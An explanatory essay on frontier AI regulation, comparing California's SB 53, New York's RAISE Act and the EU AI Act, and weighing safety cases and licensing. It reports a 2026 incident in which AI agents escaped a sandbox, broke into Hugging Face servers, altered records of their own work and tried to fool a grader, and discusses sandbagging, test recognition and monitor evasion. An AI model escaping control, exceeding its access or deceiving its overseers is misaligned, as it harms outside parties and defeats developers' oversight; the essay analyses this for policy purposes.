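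The table also undervalues tests, because it counts only the harm that a rule prevents directly. A test can help a government decide whether to impose a more expensive rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would cause the $1 trillion disaster. Delaying every such model would cost $50 billion and save $20 billion on average, so it is a bad policy. Now suppose the government first requires a $100 million test that detects 20% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. There is a 4% chance that the test finds danger, in which case the delay saves $100 billion and costs $50 billion, a net gain of $50 billion. The test is therefore worth 4% of $50 billion, or $2 billion, which is twenty times its cost, if the warning comes in time and the government acts on it. Even a fairly poor test can thus be a good investment before an expensive decision.

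### When nobody knows the probability

The formula may still give an answer when people disagree about p. In the forecasting tournament on extinction, the median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Suppose these were estimates of the probability of a $1 trillion loss. Both figures are above the 0.1% needed to justify the $100 million duty and below the 50% needed to justify the $50 billion delay, so a forecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 12% should both support the duty and oppose the delay.

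They would no longer agree if the loss were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The delay would then be worth its cost if the probability were above 0.5%. That threshold is between the forecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3%, so the decision would depend on whom the government believed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify any such estimate, the formula doesn't help, because an official would have to make up a value for p and the result would be a guess presented as a calculation.

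Another problem is that as the loss L grows, the probability needed to justify acting shrinks towards zero, until even an unsupported claim that the world could end would justify any expense. The courts' refusal to accept wild guesses or mere conjecture helps prevent this, because whoever makes the claim must produce some evidence before the size of the loss counts.

One way to decide without probabilities is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. Decision theorists call this the maximin rule. In the $1 trillion example, the worst outcome of doing nothing is a loss of $1,000 billion. The worst outcome of the delay is a loss of $950 billion, which is its $50 billion cost plus the $900 billion (90%) of the disaster that it fails to avert. Maximin therefore favours the delay. But it would still favour the delay if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. The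 government would then be spending $50 billion to avert an expected loss of $100.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more broadly that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each one carries some risk. It seems to give guidance only because people notice vivid dangers, such as the disasters a new technology might cause, and overlook others, such as the deaths of anonymous people it might have saved. Suppose that delaying an AI model could mean losing the chance to prevent a $1 trillion pandemic. The worst outcome of the delay then costs more than $1 trillion, and maximin favours releasing the model. Adding one possible outcome to the list has reversed the government's decision.

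Sunstein still thought it could make sense to guard against the worst outcome if it would be catastrophic and nobody could assign it a probability, so long as governments considered the cost of their precautions and the new risks they would create. The philosopher John Rawls had set similar conditions for maximin. He thought it reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, when some options could end in an outcome they could not accept, and when they care little about what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum. A long delay to AI fits the last condition badly, because patients waiting for better treatments care a great deal about the gains. A duty to report incidents fits it much better, because it sacrifices little.

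Precaution can carry real risks, as the replacement of lead in petrol shows. Refiners increasingly turned to MTBE, an additive that also reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States (McGarity, 2004, *MTBE*). Removing lead was still the right decision. McGarity blames regulatory failures and identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented the crisis or made it much smaller.

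The Clean Air Act required the EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. In *Ethyl*, Wright observed that this requirement did not strictly apply because the EPA was only reducing lead, not prohibiting it. A government that delays an AI model could usefully consider the likely replacement even if no law requires it, since customers may switch to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

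## Duties that apply before any harm has occurred

Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA needed evidence of risk or wide exposure before it could order a test. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union avoid this problem by applying to a developer once it trains a large enough model, whether or not anyone has evidence that the model is dangerous. Most of the duties are procedural: developers must write down how they manage severe risks, disclose much of what they write, and report certain incidents.

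### California's SB 53

Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total includes later fine-tuning.

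Every such developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and must tell the state about "critical safety incidents". Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide when a model's abilities have become dangerous, what they do then, how they protect the weights from theft, and how they respond to incidents. The framework must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

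The state requires the framework to cover this list of topics but leaves the content to each company, so each company sets its own danger thresholds. Once a company publishes its framework, it has a legal duty to follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Large developers' transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, developers send a summary of risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months. These summaries are confidential and cover internal use.

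SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

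According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's supporters responded to opponents by removing independent audits from earlier drafts, which would have begun in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, lists two more changes. The maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, and some kinds of incident became reportable only if they "actually result in harm", a limit that mattered a great deal in the summer of 2026.

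The Attorney General enforces SB 53. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but faces no fine under the law if it fails to.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version included a substantive rule prohibiting large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to report when a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had been hurt.

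Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 removed the prohibition on risky releases and replaced most of the original bill with California's approach, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the $500 million revenue test and the published framework.

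New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file disclosures with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. This office can make rules, so it could clarify an ambiguous duty without waiting for the legislature. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works in practice.

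### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding the EU threshold or learning that it will.

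A developer whose model exceeds the computing-power threshold can argue that the model is too weak to pose systemic risk, but the developer must prove it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its test performance, number of users and reach among businesses. The duties do not depend on revenue, so a start-up with no income has the same duties as Google.

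Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail. Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing the code or by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

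The code differs most from the American laws in how it treats loss of control. It requires every signatory to assess this risk along with three others: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources. Before selling a model, signatories must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

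Signatories give their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The office can also demand further information. Signatories publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the European public may learn less than Californians do, even though European officials learn more.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the act did not let the Commission fine developers for breaking them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

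| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Computing trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
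| Public documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Documents for officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months | Disclosures to the Department of Financial Services | Full safety framework and model reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
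| Loss of control | Companies must plan for it, but report it only if it injures someone or involves dangerous deception | Closely follows California | One of four risks that signatories must assess |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. A 3% fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Suppose that publishing an unfavourable test result would cost such a company $10 million in lost sales. A $1 million fine would not make disclosure worthwhile even if the state was certain to catch the omission, while a $1.5 billion fine would if the chance of getting caught was above about 0.67% ($10 million ÷ $1.5 billion). Courts and regulators rarely impose the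 maximum, and a company could commit several violations at once, but in California reputational risk probably matters more than the fine.

### Federal opposition

President Trump has tried to discourage state laws of this kind. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies would not face "50 discordant State ones". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Hochul approved the RAISE Act just after this order.

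An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order has not stopped California or New York. Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's law three months after the order, and Illinois has since passed a similar law. There is still no comprehensive federal law on AI.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then comply by following those. But advocates of stronger regulation have worried that Congress might adopt SB 53's modest duties for the whole country and override anything tougher. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom himself as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

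### Why the laws count computing power

Regulating models according to what they can do, as legislators would prefer, is difficult because nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights, and tests find only the abilities that testers think to look for. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities also couldn't be enforced until somebody had found those abilities, which would be too late to require developers to look for them.

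Computing power is much easier to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. For each token in the training data, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations again. If a model has N weights and trains on D tokens, the total is therefore approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 34 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the American threshold of 10²⁶. Training one with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold of 10²⁵. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶. Few companies can afford that much computing, so the American threshold exempts nearly all start-ups without a separate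 rule.

More computing power has generally produced more capable models, so the amount used in training is a reasonable basis for deciding which developers should look for danger. It is a poor predictor of what they will find, because a model's abilities also depend on the quality of its data and training methods, and its safety depends on what it learned to do with those abilities. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations could be safer than one trained with 10²⁵.

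A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. A developer could then match a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 with one that takes 5 × 10²⁵ in 2029, and neither American law would cover the later model. Developers can get there sooner through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Both states' laws count the operations used to train and modify a model, but they do not clearly include those used to train the larger model it imitates.

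The threshold also does not account for how a developer runs a model after training. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If 700 agents each processed five million tokens with a model of 100 billion weights, they would use 7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 0.001% of the 10²⁶ threshold. Yet the number of agents, their tools and the missing safeguards contributed greatly to the damage at Hugging Face.

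Newsom complained in his 2024 veto that a size threshold would miss small, specialised models. The legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53, which requires an annual review of its definitions, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But the legislature removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation, so California must pass a new law to update an outdated threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold itself and can designate individual models that fall below it. This is more flexible, but it makes it harder for companies to predict which rules will apply to them.

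The revenue test also leaves a gap, because it measures whether a company can afford the paperwork rather than how dangerous its model is. A company that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells very little could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid most of SB 53.

These errors are tolerable as long as the duties are light, but the threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it required a company to stop.

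### Was the Hugging Face attack a "critical safety incident"?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53. Hundreds of agents had escaped OpenAI's control and broken into another company, which is close to what many people imagine a law on catastrophic AI risk to be about. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

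1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

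When OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, nobody was killed or injured and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, so deception is the only category of incident in California's AI law that could still apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* omits this category, describing the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Under the deception category, a developer may have to report an incident before anyone is hurt.

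The agents tried to deceive, since some altered the records of their own work and hundreds looked for ways to fool a grader. OpenAI would have operated such a grader, so fooling it would have meant fooling OpenAI. It is less clear that the agents used deception to escape the sandbox, because they exploited software flaws and used login details they had no right to, which a court might call breaking in rather than lying. An agent also disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but it was deceiving Hugging Face, and the law covers only deception of the developer.

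OpenAI could reply that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its monitors. That may not matter, because the law refers to a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, which seems to describe the purpose of the deception, not its success.

The law excludes deception only where the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to find out whether agents could exploit a flaw in an assigned program, not whether they would falsify records or deceive their developer, so the exclusion probably does not apply. If the exclusion covered anything a model did during any test, a developer would have no duty to report even a very dangerous escape during a test unless it killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic damage.

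The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. The case for reporting is that SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and agents that can take over 41 production servers might do far more damage at a hospital or a power company. But the law sets no baseline for measuring an increase. The agents may have had the same abilities and tendencies before July, so the attack may have revealed a risk without adding to it. The word "demonstrates" fits an event that reveals a risk, but a company deciding whether to report its own failure could reasonably read the clause as covering only events that add to the risk.

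The attack seems to have qualified, though not by much. But Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, so the public did not yet know about the altered transcripts. An official who knew only that agents had broken out and attacked a company would have had little reason to apply the deception category.

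OpenAI is not publicly known to have filed a report under SB 53. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say it had filed a report. If the law applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it connected its agents to the attack, the 15-day reporting deadline was August 4. OpenAI could have filed a report confidentially, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents reported to it, but it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

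Earlier bills would have given a clearer answer. SB 1047 covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and Wiener believes it would have applied to the attack. New York's original RAISE Act used nearly the same words. Neither bill required deception or an injury. Both required some evidence of increased risk, so a company could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

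In Europe, the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that the main research model falls outside the act because it was never on sale. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents, because customers were already using it.

### What the duties have produced

Supporters present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later and perhaps stricter laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's approach as "structured transparency". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls it a response to the evidence dilemma, because companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. Several people who worked on that report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: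 one writer to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI.

Companies have published the required documents. Anthropic released a framework written for SB 53 before the law took effect. But the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, so it is hard to tell how much the law added. Its clearest contribution is to make companies' promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Companies write their own frameworks, so they can word them loosely enough to make such disputes hard to settle.

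A developer can also rewrite its safety commitments. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 does not prevent this, but it requires a company that changes its framework to disclose the change and give reasons, so critics can at least see it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She is unusually well placed to know, so her uncertainty more than seven months after the law took effect is good evidence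 for the objection. In September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as an attempt to stop companies from being the sole judges of their own technology.

Most of what the public knows about the summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosure and outside investigation. Hugging Face discovered the attack, OpenAI chose to publish its findings, and METR investigated on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require a report of that incident either.

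The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, obtained more through an ordinary investigation. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), his complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out for something every major AI company has found.

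SB 53 was supposed to produce this kind of evidence, but the public has seen none from it in this case. The problem seems to be the definition of an incident more than reporting duties in general. Legislators had narrowed that definition to exclude most events that harmed nobody, although an escape that harms nobody is the most useful kind to learn from.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 and extend it to models still in training and testing (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations, published on November 18, include wider reporting, due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a duty to disclose how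 much computing power a company uses to automate AI research (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

A wider definition could overwhelm the officials who read the reports. Anthropic found that its new model got around restrictions in up to 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from its own staff's use. At that rate, a company whose model produces a million outputs a day could have to report as many as 36,500 events a year, most of them trivial, whereas an office could study 80 a year from one company fairly closely. It might be better to require a report only when an agent enters a system that its developer has no permission to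 use. Investigators can establish that from access records without explaining why the agent did it, and the rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident whether or not anyone was hurt.

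## Proof of safety before release and the power to block it

Under reporting rules, developers still decide whether to release a model. Several bills before the US Congress would either require developers to show that a model is safe enough before anyone uses it, or let the government block a model it considers too dangerous.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose developers submit 100 models, and reviewers can show that 60 are safe and 10 are dangerous but can't tell about the other 30. Then 90 models go on sale if the government has to prove danger, but only 60 if developers have to prove safety. Better tests shrink the undecided group and opacity enlarges it, so the burden of proof decides more cases when models are hard to explain.

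### What a safety case contains

In several dangerous industries, companies meet this burden with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In 2024 Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed that frontier AI developers write them too.

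A safety case starts with a testable claim, which has to be more specific than "this AI agent is safe." Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that maintains software for businesses, and expects customers to run it 10 million times a year. The developer might claim that the agent will break into outsiders' systems no more than once a year on average, provided customers keep its monitoring software switched on.

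The developer divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, arguing in this case that the agent will rarely attempt a break-in and that the safeguards will stop nearly every attempt.

Each smaller claim then needs evidence. The developer runs the agent 30,000 times on realistic work and sees no attempted break-in. By the rule of three, the agent probably attempts one in at most 1 of every 10,000 runs. The developer then orders the agent to attack, and the safeguards stop it 3,000 times out of 3,000, so they probably miss at most 1 attempt in 1,000. Multiplying these figures gives

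10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

The evidence therefore just about supports the claim. A reviewer then looks for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. If the agent recognised 90% of the realistic tests and behaved well only in those, just 3,000 runs would be evidence about real use. The agent might then attempt a break-in once in every 1,000 runs, or 10,000 times a year, and succeed about 10 times. To restore the original claim, the developer would need 30,000 ordered attacks without a miss.

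The reviewer could also question the multiplication, which assumes that the agent is no more likely to attack when the safeguards are weak. Suppose the monitoring software fails unnoticed in 1% of runs, and the agent attacks only when it detects such a failure. All of its 1,000 attempts a year could then succeed. Neither set of tests would have revealed this, because the safeguards were working throughout.

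### Inability, safeguards and trust

A developer can argue that an agent cannot cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the agent would not try to cause it. Opacity affects these arguments to different degrees.

Inability is the simplest argument to defend. If an agent cannot break into a well-defended server even when experts have worked hard to help it, its intentions hardly matter. But a poor result may mean that the agent underperformed on purpose, or that the testers never found the right instructions or tools. A developer can reduce this doubt by training a copy of the model specifically to hack and checking whether it still fails. Developers of the strongest models can no longer use this argument for hacking, since agents took over 41 production servers at Hugging Face. It may still work for harms that require abilities these models lack.

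A developer arguing from safeguards assumes that the agent will try to cause harm and shows that the sandbox, permissions and monitors would stop it. This argument requires the least knowledge of what happens inside the model, because engineers can order the model to attack and count how often it succeeds. They still have to assume that the model tried as hard under orders as it would unprompted. Current results are also not especially good. In the SHADE-Arena tests, Mythos 5.1 completed its harmful side task undetected 16–17% of the time even when the monitor could read its reasoning. If monitoring were the only safeguard and missed 16% of attacks, an agent that attacked 1,000 times a year would succeed about 160 times.

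Opacity most weakens a safety argument based on trust, in which the developer has to show that the agent would not attack even if it could. The developer has to rely on tests that the model may recognise, written reasoning that may omit its plans, and interpretability tools that explain only part of what it does. Research on whether models would attack also started later than research on what they are able to do. Shora writes in the Hindustan Times that developers evaluate models mainly on what they can do and should spend more on studying their tendencies, such as seeking power.

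As models improve, fewer developers will be able to argue that their systems are incapable of serious harm, and safeguards will have to withstand better attacks. Safety cases will then depend more on showing that the systems can be trusted, which is where the evidence is weakest. A developer could avoid this by giving its agent fewer permissions or selling it for narrower uses, which would make its safety easier to demonstrate but the product less valuable.

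The reviewer also has to be able to find these weaknesses. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly to the private sector, and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. A government that required safety cases without hiring such researchers would have to take the developers' word for much of what the safety cases contain.

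### Terms that only compliant developers accept

A company may know about faults that it leaves out of its safety case. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask whether a regulator could set licence terms that would deter such a company from applying. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee for a licence, and its test results determine how much it may earn. Ideally, every compliant provider would expect a profit and every other provider would expect at best to break even, so only compliant providers would apply.

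This can work when the rule is simple. Suppose a model complies if it gives unsafe answers to fewer than 10% of test requests. The provider pays a $1 million fee and may earn about $1.11 million ($1 million ÷ 0.9) if its model answers a randomly chosen request safely, and nothing otherwise. A provider whose model fails 5% of the time expects to earn about $1.06 million, so it applies. One whose model fails 16% of the time expects to earn about $0.93 million, so it does not. The regulator does not need to know beforehand which providers' models comply.

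A checklist can make this impossible. Suppose the regulator instead requires that fewer than 10% of answers be unsafe because they help with hacking, and fewer than 10% because they help with biological weapons. Model A fails 16% of the time on hacking and never on biology, and Model B does the reverse. Each model breaks one rule, but a provider can toss a coin for every request to decide whether A or B answers it. The combined service fails 8% of the time on each, so it meets both rules even though neither model has improved.

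Whatever the fees and earnings, the regulator must either make the licence profitable for a forbidden model or drive away a permitted one. The service uses each model half the time, so its expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn alone. If neither A nor B can expect to earn more than the fee, the service can't either. An honest provider with a single model that fails 8% of the time on each subject would produce the same test results, so it would also expect no profit, even though it complies.

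Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator who sees only test results can attract every compliant provider and deter every other one if, and only if, the forbidden patterns of results form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of forbidden patterns is also forbidden, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. In one simulation, the regulator forbade three patterns. In each, two of the three possible outcomes occurred 35% of the time and the third occurred 30% of the time, with a different outcome at 30% in each pattern. A provider that mixed the three patterns equally produced each outcome a third of the time. A regulator that compared this result with each forbidden pattern separately granted the provider a profitable licence, while a regulator that also forbade mixtures did not.

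Forbidding mixtures therefore closes the loophole, but it excludes some compliant providers. The regulator could also require a total failure rate below 10%, which would exclude A, B and their mixture, since all three fail 16% of the time. However, that rule would accept a model that failed on biology 9% of the time and on nothing else. This is a serious drawback because safety rules often exist to prevent the worst kind of failure, even when it is uncommon.

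The scheme also shows how accurate a test has to be. If a non-compliant provider pays a fee C to apply and can earn at most R if it passes, its chance of passing must be no more than C/R, or applying will be profitable on average. A company that could earn $10 billion from a release and risks only $10 million will be deterred only if a non-compliant model passes at most 0.1% of the time. A regulator with a less accurate test would need a much higher fee or a large penalty for failure.

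Singh and colleagues assume that providers know how their models will score and that test results reflect real use. The scheme therefore deals better with corporate secrecy than with opacity. Under it, a company that knows its model is dangerous has a reason to stay out of the market, but a company that doesn't know will apply for approval in good faith.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

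The US government has already blocked frontier models without publishing a standard for doing so. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to create a framework under which developers could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. His order said nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

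According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*, the department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic replied that other models already on sale could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the flaw as potentially narrow, meaning it would not have unlocked the model for every purpose. The dispute was therefore about how much risk the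 flaw added, and the government disclosed no specific threat that would have helped settle it. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

The department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated the terms in private, so other developers could not learn from them what the government would accept.

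On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

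Conner, a critic of the order, allows that the government's action on Fable 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without a stated standard or published evidence, outsiders cannot check whether it was legitimate. A developer also cannot write a safety case for a standard it has never seen. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the arrangement an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

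Legal authority was another weakness. Just Security argued that the president could not create a compulsory approval process without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. The Commerce Department avoided that problem by using its export powers, but these were a poor fit. As the Atlantic Council points out, export controls on AI normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, rather than barring a whole class of users from an entire service.

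### Who must prove what in the proposed laws

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ from one another, and from a draft that Anthropic has circulated, in where they place the burden of proof.

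| Proposal | What the developer must do | When the government could block a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | When it refuses approval | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meet federal safety standards and admit government evaluators | When the model seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Publish and follow a safety framework; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier's assessment | When the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary |
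| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish findings and undergo outside evaluation | When there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

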